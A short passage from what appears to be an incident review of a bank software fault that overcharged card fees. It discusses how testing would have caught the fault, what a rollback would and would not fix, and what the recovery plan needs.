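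The testers would have caught the fault if they had used the card team's example at step 4. If everyone had missed it, going back to the old program on 2 March would have stopped further overcharging but not returned any money. The old program would also have applied the old 1.5% rate to March purchases, so the bank's recovery plan needs both a copy of that program and a way to correct individual fees.
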